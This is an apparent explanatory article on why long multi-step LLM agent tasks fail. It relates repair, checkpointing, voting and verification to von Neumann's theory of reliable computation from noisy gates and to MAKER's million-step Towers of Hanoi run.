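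In one puzzle, OpenAI's o4-mini had to swap two rows of n checkers, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. It made almost no errors on most moves, but once n reached 12 it got a few of them wrong more than half the time, usually because it left out a checker when copying a long row of the same colour. With no chance of recovery, a single move like this limits success to less than 50%, however accurate the others are. The model solved 14% of puzzles with 11 checkers a side and none with 12. Taking a vote among several calls at each move raised these figures to 76% and 16%, but voting doesn't help when most of the calls make the same mistake.

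LEAD, their alternative, first asks the model for the next move several times. If the answers differ, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and a vote among these predictions decides the move. With LEAD, o4-mini solved all the puzzles with 11 checkers, 56% of those with 12 and 76% of those with 13, using about 15 times as many tokens as single isolated calls. In the three-state chain, LEAD lowers q at the hard moves but leaves r at zero, because it settles each move before making it and never goes back. Wang, Wu and colleagues, however, found that in their networks of facts, agents that looked ahead often recovered from an early wrong turn, while agents that chose one move at a time rarely did.

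### Restart points and the cost of long tasks

An agent that cannot repair an error may still be able to go back to a point before it. The simplest case is a task made of stages, each with a reliable check, where the agent repeats a stage until it passes. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) models the writing and verification of a program as four such stages. If each attempt passes with probability δ, a stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, and all four take 4/δ. At a δ of 0.5, that is eight attempts. The expected number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of stages, and the model has no state for permanent failure. The paper's 90,000 simulated runs match the formula, but they were drawn from the same assumed chain, so they confirm the arithmetic without testing whether real models behave this way.

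Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate how often to check. An agent makes an error at each step with probability ε. After every k steps, a perfect check costing as much as c steps either accepts the segment or sends the agent back to its start. A segment is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)^k, so it takes (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average, each costing k + c. A task of n steps has n/k segments, and its expected cost is

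T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

The expected work grows exponentially with task length if there is a single check at the end (k = n), but linearly if k is fixed. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the agent gets 99% of steps right and that a check takes as much work as one step.

| Task length in steps | Expected cost, one check at the end | Expected cost, a check every 10 steps |
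|---|---|---|
| 100 | 276 | 122 |
| 200 | 1,500 | 243 |
| 500 | 76,000 | 608 |
| 1,000 | 23 million | 1,216 |

When both ε and the effort c that a check takes are small, the best interval between checks is close to √(c/ε), which here is 10 steps. A longer interval reduces the effort spent on checks but increases the amount of repeated work.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 multiplications and additions on 16-digit numbers. The model's error rate was 4.9% per step. The power model predicted that 45% of chains would be right without checks, and 51 of 100 were. The researchers then compared intervals between checks, for checks that took as much work as 1, 4 and 16 steps. The intervals that required the least total work were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, and the formula had predicted all three. It worked even though error rates varied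 sharply between points in the chains. However, the check was a program that could compute the right answer to a whole segment by itself, and no such program is available for most of the work people give to agents.

If checks miss some errors, the success rate again declines exponentially with task length. Suppose an agent gets 5% of steps wrong, and a check after each step misses 20% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps. About 1.1% of accepted steps are then wrong, so the agent completes 33% of 100-step tasks, compared with 0.6% without checks. Requiring each step to pass two checks would raise this to 79%, but only if the checks err independently.

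Going back also requires restoring the right things. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both the agent's context and its environment, and keeps a record of earlier attempts for the agent to learn from. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in an estimated 35 of 95 cases. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

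### Where the three-state chain fails

The chain assumes that q, r and b depend only on the current state. Self-conditioning breaks this assumption because it raises the error rate after an error, even if the agent has since repaired it. Past repairs may matter too. Duan and colleagues found that after repairing one error, agents repaired 76% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. The agents may have learned from the first repair, or errors of that type may have been easy to repair. Wang and colleagues cite a similar pattern in an early coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Adding states such as "correct after one repair" can represent this memory, but each new state needs its own transition rates and more data to estimate them.

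An agent can seldom deliberately repair an error it has not noticed. In the failed runs that Hu and colleagues examined, errors took a median of 17 steps to become evident. If an error has a constant chance of becoming evident at each step, that median implies a chance of about 4%. For such errors, r could not be much above 0.04, however good the agent was at repairs. With r = 0.04, q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, survival would halve about every 49 steps, compared with every 266 steps when r is 0.5. A more realistic chain would have separate states for hidden and visible errors.

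An irreversible action can take a run straight from the correct state to the failed one. If this happens at one step in 1,000, the run's chance of avoiding failure halves every 693 steps or fewer, even if the agent repairs every other error. Restarting can also do damage, for example by making the same payment twice. Wang and colleagues report that in UndoBench, a test of recovery, repeating an action after its confirmation was lost duplicated its external effects in 53% of trials.

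Finally, the chain puts no limit on how long a repair may take, but most agents have a step limit. If an agent has q = 0.03, r = 0.1 and no fatal errors, and makes progress only in the correct state, it needs about 130 steps on average to finish a task that requires 100 steps of progress. With a limit of 120 steps, it would reach the limit before finishing in about 58% of its runs, even though every error could be repaired.

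## Classical theorems on reliable computation from unreliable parts

Repairs and imperfect checks slow exponential decay, but they don't end it if some errors still get through. In lectures given in January 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann asked whether extra copies of the parts could do better.

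His parts are gates, components that read a few bits (each 0 or 1) and output one bit. Each gate outputs the wrong bit with probability ε, independently of all the others. To show the problem, he considered a circuit that stores a single bit by passing it round a loop. If the bit starts out correct, the chance that it is correct after s cycles is

½ + ½ × (1 − 2ε)^s

If ε is 1%, the probability that the bit is right is 91% after ten cycles and 57% after 100. It approaches 50% instead of zero because a second error can cancel the first, but a bit that is right half the time carries no information. The probability's excess over 50% decays exponentially, like the probability of success in the power model.

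### Majority of three

Suppose three separate copies of a circuit compute the same bit, and each is wrong with probability e. A voter then outputs the value that at least two of them give. If the voter never errs, the result is wrong only when two or three copies are wrong, which has probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

A majority vote among three copies reduces an error rate of 10% to 2.8%. Voting again on the results of three such groups, nine copies in all, reduces it to 0.23%, and a third round, with 27 copies, reduces it to 0.0016%. When the error rate is small, each round roughly squares it and triples the result. Voting lowers error rates that start below 50% and raises those that start above it.

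But the voter is also a gate, so it errs with probability ε. The result is now wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails. The new error rate is

f(e) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3e² − 2e³)

Repeated voting settles at an error rate that another vote leaves unchanged, so that f(e) = e. Subtracting e and factoring gives

f(e) − e = (1 − 2e) × ((1 − 2ε)e² − (1 − 2ε)e + ε)

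The first factor is zero when e is ½. The second is zero when

e = ½ × (1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)))

These solutions are real and different from ½ only if ε is below 1/6. Repeated votes then move any starting error rate below 50% towards the smaller solution, which is roughly ε + 3ε². If ε is 1/6 or more, each vote raises the error rate towards 50%.

| Voter's error rate (ε) | Error rate after many rounds of voting |
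|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 16.7% or more | 50% |

With voters that err 1% of the time, for example, an initial error rate of 10% falls to 3.7%, then 1.4%, then 1.06%. With voters that err 20% of the time, the same initial rate rises to 22% and then 27%.

The threshold comes from the case where the copies are right only slightly more than half the time and so carry almost no information. A perfect vote multiplies their small advantage over 50% by 1.5, and the voter's own errors multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) exceeds 1, which requires ε < 1/6. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) generalises this calculation to voters with any odd number of inputs.

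### From storing a bit to computing

Voting only preserves information, and a machine also has to compute. When a gate combines three different bits, they can't be used to correct each other. If each input is wrong with probability e and the gate itself errs with probability ε, the output may be wrong with probability up to ε + 3e. Von Neumann therefore alternated voting with computing. If gates err 0.41% of the time, a vote reduces an error rate of 2% to 0.53%, and the next computing gate raises it back to just under 2%, so the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

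Von Neumann's proof requires ε to be below 0.73%, far less than 1/6, because it allows for the worst case at every computing gate. It also needs separate copies for each vote, so each additional layer triples the number of gates. A circuit 160 layers deep would need about 2 × 10^76 gates, more than his figure for the number of electrons in the universe.

Von Neumann called his more efficient design multiplexing. It carries each bit on a bundle of N lines and performs each operation on all of them in parallel. The bundle represents 1 if at least 93% of the lines are active and 0 if at most 7% are. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the lines and combines them in small groups, so that more of them carry the same value.

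Von Neumann calculated that with gates that err 0.5% of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 lines fails about 3% of the time. The failure rate falls to about 0.3% with 2,000 lines and to less than one in a billion with 10,000. His example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. Those eight hours contain 1.4 × 10^13 operations, so the computer needs about 14,000 lines per bundle. With 25% more lines, it would be 1,600 times as reliable. Von Neumann considered bundles this large impractical with the technology of his day.

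Multiplexing also allows the final output to be more reliable than an individual output gate, which is impossible when a single line carries the output instead of a bundle.

### How redundancy turns decay into a threshold

A simplified version of multiplexing shows how the number of copies affects the decay. Suppose several lines carry the same bit through a long series of steps. At each step, every line passes through a gate and then through its own voter, which reads all the lines. Each gate and each voter errs 1% of the time. The bit is lost only if most of the lines go wrong between one round of voting and the next.

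| Number of lines | Chance per step of losing the bit | Steps until the bit is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 in 860 | 96 |
| 5 | 1 in 13,000 | 1,500 |
| 7 | 1 in 195,000 | 22,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 2.8 million | 310,000 |

With any fixed number of lines, the advantage over a coin toss still decays exponentially, though more slowly. Each additional pair of lines makes the bit last about 15 times as long, so the number of lines has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

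The table is for voters that take every line as input. Von Neumann's restoring stage achieves a similar effect using gates with a few inputs each, but only if the gates' error rate is below a threshold. Above it, the gates add errors faster than voting removes them, and adding more lines doesn't help.

A threshold theorem states that if every gate errs independently at a rate below the threshold, any circuit can be replaced by a larger circuit of these noisy gates that computes the same function with an error rate below a fixed limit. The limit does not depend on the size of the original circuit.

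### The cost in gates and time

According to *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, 1991), Dobrushin and Ortyukov had proved that any function that needs N perfect gates needs at most a constant times N × log N noisy ones. Dobrushin and Ortyukov had also argued that some functions need this many, but Pippenger and colleagues found apparent gaps in the argument and published a new proof.

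The proof uses parity, meaning whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. Changing any input bit changes the answer, so the circuit has to receive every bit correctly. Suppose it reads each bit over several wires that each fail 10% of the time. With a million input bits and six wires per bit, an average of one bit arrives wrong on all six. With a billion bits, keeping that average at one takes nine wires per bit.

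Parity is an extreme case. In *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, Pippenger (1985) showed that "almost all" functions, in a certain sense, need only a constant factor more gates when the gates are noisy.

Correction also takes time, because some layers of the circuit are used for majority votes instead of computation. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, report that devoting about 31% of the layers to correction is enough if gates err once in 1,000 operations. The best lower bound they knew was 0.2%, so the share actually needed could have been much smaller.

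### Exact thresholds

Von Neumann showed that three-way voting fails at an ε of 1/6, but a different circuit might tolerate more noise. Later work mostly studied formulas, circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, proved that no formula can compute reliably if its gates have at most k inputs and ε is at least ½ − 1/(2k). For three-input gates, this limit is 1/3.

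This differs from communication, where a noisy line can carry messages reliably at any error rate below 50%. Pippenger explains that in communication theory the sender and receiver can do unlimited error-free computation, while in a noisy computer the parts that correct errors are noisy too.

Evans and Schulman later lowered the limit to ½ − 1/(2√k) and proved it for all circuits. Sun rederives their result by following the information about one input through the circuit. Each noisy gate passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of it. But a gate with k inputs can draw on k paths, so after d layers the information that remains is at most

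(k × (1 − 2ε)²)^d

If the expression in the outer brackets is less than 1, the information decays exponentially with depth. In a simple chain without redundancy, where each gate has one input, this happens at any error rate between 0 and 100%. With more inputs per gate, the additional paths can make up for the loss along each path, as long as ε is small enough.

Hajek and Weller proved that 1/6 is the exact threshold for formulas with three-input gates. They put many rounds of voting between computing steps to compute reliably at error rates just below it. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the threshold for every odd k. In these formulas, reliable computation is possible exactly when repeated majority votes can preserve a bit indefinitely. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved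 that the threshold for two-input gates is (3 − √7)/4.

| Inputs per gate | Exact threshold for formulas | Upper limit for all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

Circuits that reuse intermediate results might work at error rates between the two columns. Unger conjectured that circuits built from two-input gates can't work at those rates, and Sun still listed the general question as open in 2025.

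### The quantum threshold theorem

The best-known successor to these results is the quantum threshold theorem, which several groups proved in the late 1990s. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum bit, and reading it generally disturbs it, so a simple majority vote is impossible. An error-correcting code instead spreads one quantum bit over several. Measurements that compare these bits reveal errors but not the stored value.

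If the code can correct any single error, the encoded bit fails only when at least two errors occur together. An error rate of p therefore becomes roughly Cp², where C depends on the code and the circuit. Encoding the encoded bits again repeats the squaring. If C is 100, an error rate of 0.1% falls to 0.01%, then 0.0001%, then one in ten billion. The threshold is 1/C, or 1% in this example. The overhead grows as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size.

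### Conditions of the proofs

The classical proofs assume independent faults, which von Neumann called unrealistic because a part's error rate may depend on its inputs, age and history. If three copies are each wrong 10% of the time, including 2% of cases in which a common cause makes all three wrong at once, a perfect majority vote has an error rate of 3.9%, compared with 2.8% if the faults were independent. Adding copies cannot bring the rate below 2%. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves more generally that voting has an error floor whenever a shared cause can make the copies wrong more often than right.

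Errors can also become dependent on one another inside the machine. Von Neumann warned that if the same lines keep meeting in the same gates, errors may persist from one step to the next. Multiplexing therefore shuffles the lines. He suggested a specific way to shuffle them but did not prove that it works.

The outputs must also come from a finite set, so that correct copies agree exactly and a voter can count them. Correct copies of written text seldom agree exactly. Von Neumann considered a machine that would represent a number between 0 and 1 by the share of active lines in a bundle. Even with 20,000 lines, each operation would add noise of about 1%, and after a moderate number of operations the values would be close to random. He proposed pushing each value towards the nearest of a fixed set of levels, which makes the set of outputs finite again. The set can have more than two members,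 and *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) studies thresholds for such sets.

The proofs start from a known circuit that would give the right answer if no gate failed. Their constructions protect against gate failures but not design errors, because three perfect copies of a wrong design all give the same wrong answer. Hajek and Weller also assume that the original inputs are free of errors and that every gate fails at exactly the rate ε. The exact rate matters because a formula that works with noise may not work without it. If gates may fail at rates below ε, Hajek and Weller could guarantee reliable computation only for ε below 8.4%.

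Finally, correction must happen throughout the computation because, as Gács (1986) points out, stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it. Suppose three separate lines carry the same bit through 100 steps, each with a 1% error rate per step, followed by one perfect vote at the end. Each line is wrong 43% of the time, and the vote reduces this only to 40%. If voting instead happens after every step, as in the table of lines above, the error rate is about 10%, even though the voters themselves err 1% of the time.

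## Redundancy applied to agents: voting at each step

Von Neumann's machines vote on every bit throughout a computation. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the steps of a language model's task. Its system, MAKER, solved a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, using a small model that got about one move in a thousand wrong.

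The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. Models that wrote out the whole solution in one reply did well with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

### How MAKER chooses a move

MAKER prompts the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The prompt omits all earlier moves, so a long history or old mistakes can't make the model more error-prone.

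The system repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. An ordinary program counts the votes and passes the winning position to the next step.

MAKER also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and queries the model again, because both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The error rate was about 10% for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

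### Success and cost

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The vote ends when one of the two is k votes ahead. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, and swap the right and wrong votes. The wrong answer wins the swapped sequence. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, which gives

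P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

P(all n steps right) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−n)

If p is 0.999, the odds that a single answer is right are 999 to 1. With a required lead of one vote (k = 1), the chance of getting a million steps right is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two squares the odds to about a million to one and raises the chance to 37%. A lead of three raises the odds to about a billion to one and the chance to 99.9%. Each additional vote in the required lead allows tasks to be about 1,000 times as long at the same reliability.

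To keep the chance of failing the whole task to a small value δ, the lead has to be about

k ≈ ln(n/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, n, as the number of lines did in the simplified version of multiplexing. Each call adds 2p − 1 votes to the right answer's lead on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls, and the total number of calls is proportional to n ln n. The table shows what is needed for a 90% chance of completing a million steps.

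| Accuracy per step (p) | Lead required (k) | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.55 | 81 | 810 |

Meyerson and colleagues also calculated the cost of asking for m moves in each call. Two answers agree only if all their moves agree, which is rare for long answers. For a given k, the cost is 1/p^(m − 1) times that of asking for one move per call, so it grows exponentially with m. This growth matters only when m is large. At an accuracy of 0.999, ten moves per call would cost just 1% more than one, while 1,000 would cost 2.7 times as much and 10,000 about 22,000 times as much. The formula ignores any drop in accuracy as answers get longer, which would strengthen the case for single moves.

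### The run with 20 disks

For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which does not reason at length before it answers. They had measured several models on random steps and calculated which would be cheapest for a 95% chance of success. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but its higher price outweighed that advantage. The error rates barely changed between small puzzles and large ones. For gpt-4.1-mini, the formula gave k = 3.

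MAKER got every move right, but one perfect run alone rules out only success rates below about 5%. The voting records provide better evidence. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. The run would also have succeeded under a weaker rule, in which the first answer to reach three votes wins.

However, the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps in the whole run. Both votes were wrong at far more steps than that when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers made these shared errors less common, which mattered more than the small improvement it also made to average accuracy.

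One step took 18 rounds of voting. Disk 2 was at the top of the third peg, and disk 14 was at the bottom. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of these answers then listed disk 13 at the bottom of the peg, and others listed it at the top. MAKER counted these as different answers because it votes on the move and the new position together. This split the votes for the wrong move, which helped the right answer win.

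### Conditions that the puzzle met

MAKER's program counts votes without error, so the 1/6 limit on the error rate of a noisy three-input voter does not apply to it. Most of the other conditions of the classical proofs have counterparts here, and the puzzle met them unusually well.

The strategy in MAKER's prompt replaces the known circuit that the classical proofs start from. It tells the model to move disk 1 to the next peg in a fixed direction if the previous move did not involve disk 1, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is. Models often suggest this strategy themselves, so finding it is not the hard part of this puzzle. The experiment tests only whether a model can carry out a plan, which Meyerson and colleagues distinguish from the insight needed to make one. They also accept that a short program could solve the puzzle, and treat it as a test of reliability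 over many steps.

Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers match. This is simple when each answer is a move and a list of disks, because they can be compared exactly. Two paragraphs or programs can be equivalent without being identical, so comparing them takes judgment, and if a language model does the judging, it can introduce errors into the vote.

The position of the disks contains everything the model needs to know, but in most agent work, part of the situation is hidden. If the agent that could not find Alex Turner had taken a vote, every copy would have had the same incomplete view of the company's chat. Voting also has to happen before the agent acts. Several copies can each propose a message, but a later vote can't undo one that has already been sent.

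*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) shows that a task can fail when voting covers only part of the work. One model, the driver, had to calculate an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent tool calls. Separate copies of the same model did the arithmetic for each call, and a vote among three answers corrected most of their errors. Nothing checked the driver, which carried the intermediate results from one call to the next. Most runs that failed did so because the driver passed on wrong values, and correcting all the arithmetic did not make those runs succeed.

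### Hard steps and correlated votes

For voting to work, the right answer has to be the most likely one at every step, and high average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the model gets one particular step right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of getting that step right to 23%, and a lead of ten reduces it to 1.7%. The whole run can't have a higher chance of success than that step. Testing beforehand can easily miss such a step, since a test of 10,000 steps chosen at random from a million has a 1% chance of including it.

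Pushkin and Abbé applied MAKER's voting rule to their checkers puzzle, accepting an answer once it led by three votes. Adding more votes did not get their model past its hard moves.

The effect of hard steps can also be described as correlation between votes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* gives each step its own error rate, which is the same for all copies of the model. Given that rate, the copies err independently, but they tend to fail at the same steps. As the number of votes grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of steps at which a copy is more likely to be wrong than right.

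In the paper's simplest example, all copies give the same result with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. If one copy errs with probability ε, voting can't reduce the error rate below ρε. With illustrative values of 5.5% for ε and 0.12 for ρ, this floor is 0.7%, which limits success on a 100-step task to about 52%. Correlation alone doesn't determine how well voting works, because other error patterns with the same correlation could put the floor anywhere between zero and 3.1%. At 3.1%, success on the same task would be at most 5%.

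Over a million steps with ε at 0.1%, the correlation ρ has to be below about one in 10,000 for a 90% chance of success. Meyerson and colleagues had checked for shared errors by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and no step was wrong both times. But with an error rate near one in 1,000, each test had only about ten errors, so there could easily have been no overlap even if one error in ten tended to recur. The full run is much better evidence that shared errors were rare on this puzzle.

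Aksu converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. When the correlation between votes is 0.1, even 1,000 votes are equivalent to only about ten independent ones. To make errors less alike, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models. MAKER did neither, and it sampled its answers with very little randomness, which tends to make repeated answers similar.

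If voting has an error floor, letting a single copy think longer may be better. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* compares the two at equal cost. A large enough vote wins if its error floor is below one copy's error rate with unlimited thinking. In one of the paper's examples, a copy errs 16% of the time on its normal budget and 8% with unlimited thinking, so voting wins if ρ is below about 0.5.

Measurements on other tasks confirm that voting helps less when attempts repeat the same error. *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026) tested models that solve visual puzzles by drawing the solution. On one set of path-finding puzzles, wrong drawings took many different routes. At least one of ten drawings was right for 91.5% of these puzzles, and the most common route was right for 80.8%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a second attempt repeated the first one's wrong route 55% of the time. Voting could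 not correct those errors, but discarding attempts with illegal pushes before the vote raised the share of levels solved to 84.7%. This filter is similar to MAKER's rule for discarding answers, but it checks the move itself instead of looking for signs of confusion.

*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports a worse failure. When models checked steps in mathematical solutions, majority voting cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B on one measure from 76% to 32%. The paper attributes this to a wrong rule of thumb that the model applied consistently, but that can't be the whole explanation. Whenever a majority is wrong, at least half the votes are wrong, so voting can at most double the average error rate. It could not have raised an error rate of 24% to 68%. The answers that went into the vote must have been less accurate than the single answers in the comparison.

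### Checking instead of voting

Better voting rules could save some calls, but only up to a point. Zhao and colleagues, in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, proved a lower limit for any method that samples answers at the current step, gets no sign of whether they are right, and can't go back. Let γ, which may be at most ½, be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the likeliest wrong one. On the hardest tasks of this kind, the expected number of calls is at least

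(n / (4γ²)) × ln(n / (8δ))

With two possible answers and an accuracy of 60%, γ is 0.2. An agent then needs at least 88 calls per step to have a 90% chance of completing a million steps, compared with about 200 under MAKER's rule. Halving γ roughly quadruples the minimum. The proof uses tasks in which everything an agent sees after a wrong turn looks exactly as it would on the right path. In real tasks, errors often become visible later, so an agent that can go back may need fewer calls.

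With a perfect check at each step, the number of calls per step no longer grows with the logarithm of the task's length. The agent retries until an answer passes, which takes 1.7 attempts on average at 60% accuracy. If a check takes as much compute as a model call, each step takes the equivalent of about 3.3 calls instead of 200.

Imperfect checks can also be far cheaper than votes. Aksu shows that an answer's odds of being right after it passes a check are

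odds after = odds before × Λ

where Λ is the probability that the check accepts a right answer divided by the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 55% of the time, and each check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Λ is then 4. The odds start at 1.2 to 1, and after five independent checks they are about 1,250 to 1, an error rate of 0.08%. Counting the answers that fail, this takes about 33 calls. To get the error rate down to 0.1%, Aksu estimates that a vote of fixed size would need about 1,400 calls, while MAKER's rule would need about 350.

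In a choice between two answers, voting helps only if the model is right more than half the time, but checking helps whenever Λ is above 1, even at a step the model usually gets wrong. Seven of the same checks could raise a model's accuracy from 10% to 99.9% in about 380 calls.

These figures depend on the checks making independent mistakes. A second check that examines the same evidence in the same way adds little, and its effective Λ approaches 1. If the model that proposed moving disk 13 also checks the move, it may misread the peg again. A program that applies the puzzle's rules would not repeat that mistake. When the agent is writing software, running a test avoids the same problem. These checks help only at steps where they are available.

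### Losses from splitting the work

MAKER loses no information between steps, because each call passes the complete position to the next. On very long tasks, this matters as much as the voting. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, if each handoff has a small chance h of losing something essential, the chance of success over n steps is at most about e^(−nh), however many copies vote. With a million handoffs and an h of one in 100,000, the chance of success is below 0.005%.

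On shorter tasks, an imperfect handoff can still be better than a long context. The paper tested this by having gpt-oss-20b track an account balance through a series of transactions. Some transactions cancelled earlier ones, so the model also had to remember amounts. In one system, a single agent processed the whole list in one conversation. In the other, a fresh agent took over after every five transactions, with a note from the previous agent. Neither system used voting. The table shows how often each got the final balance right.

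| Transactions | One agent throughout | A fresh agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with a short context to 71% when the context exceeded 36,000 tokens. The notes added much less error than the long context did, but the split system still failed nine times in ten on the longest lists.

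A stronger model has less to gain. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, in which each problem needed an earlier answer. When the model solved a whole chain in one call, it got the final answer right for 65 chains. When it solved the problems one by one, seeing only the earlier results it needed and doing a check after each problem, it got the final answer right for all 70. The difference of five chains could be due to chance, and the step-by-step method used about two and a half times as much input text.

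*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) estimated much larger losses for research agents. The study looked at 16,082 searches and counted a result as carried forward if the agent's next turn mentioned its address or the distinctive words of its title. When a search returned a single result, the agent carried it forward 57% of the time. From 1,012 runs of multi-agent systems, the study also estimated that agents correctly understood 94% of the instructions from other agents. Multiplying the two rates gives 54%, so each extra level of agents would lose almost half the findings.

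That is probably too pessimistic. The 57% comes from a single agent reading its own search results, and it includes useless results that the agent rightly ignored. The estimate for instructions relies largely on runs of one system. Even so, a chain of written summaries would have to lose several orders of magnitude less than this to support tasks as long as MAKER's.

The study still gives a reason to split large tasks. The top agent keeps its context for the whole task, and fewer wrong items enter that context if other agents summarise the material first. In the study's model, two or three levels of agents are best for typical tasks.

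### Tasks without a supplied plan

In a first attempt at a task without a supplied plan, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini multiply large numbers. They used separate calls to propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, solve the smallest parts, and vote on the proposed splits and answers. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95% of six-digit multiplications right. Multiplication is an easy case, though, because there are well-known ways to split it and every part has one exact answer.

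*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for business tasks such as processing financial documents. Its authors work for Lyzr, which sells agent software. A planning model divides the task into small actions, several different models perform each action, and the system groups answers with the same meaning before counting them. If the vote is close, the system asks for more answers, up to 13 in total.

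The paper reports a reliability improvement of 14,700 times, to 3.4 errors per million actions. That factor is an assumed error rate of 5% divided by 3.4 per million. If the errors are independent, five votes reduce 5% to about 0.12%, and 13 votes reduce it to about one in a million. But if all the models share the same outcome 12% of the time, the error rate can't fall below 0.6%, or 6,000 per million, however many of them vote. Using different models may reduce this overlap, but counting the votes correctly on each action would still not fix a bad plan.

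Letting a model divide the work can also make results worse. In *VReAct* (2026), a small pilot study of agents that look up answers, one of 12 runs that followed a generated plan succeeded, compared with 12 of 15 runs without one. The plans typically had four parts and the agents had 12 steps in total. That left three steps for each part, enough to find a document, read it and finish, but not to search again.

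Voting can be applied to the plan itself, but planning may be a step that a model consistently gets wrong. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examined 60 votes on workflow plans by GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3.5-9B in which the winning plan had been marked wrong. In 57 of them, the winning plan contained a planning mistake, and the other three were correct plans in a different form. In one case, the plan that won by 22 votes to 2 used a tool for assessing damage to buildings when the task called for one that detects changes on a map. Asking a language model to pick the best plan did not reliably do better than the vote.
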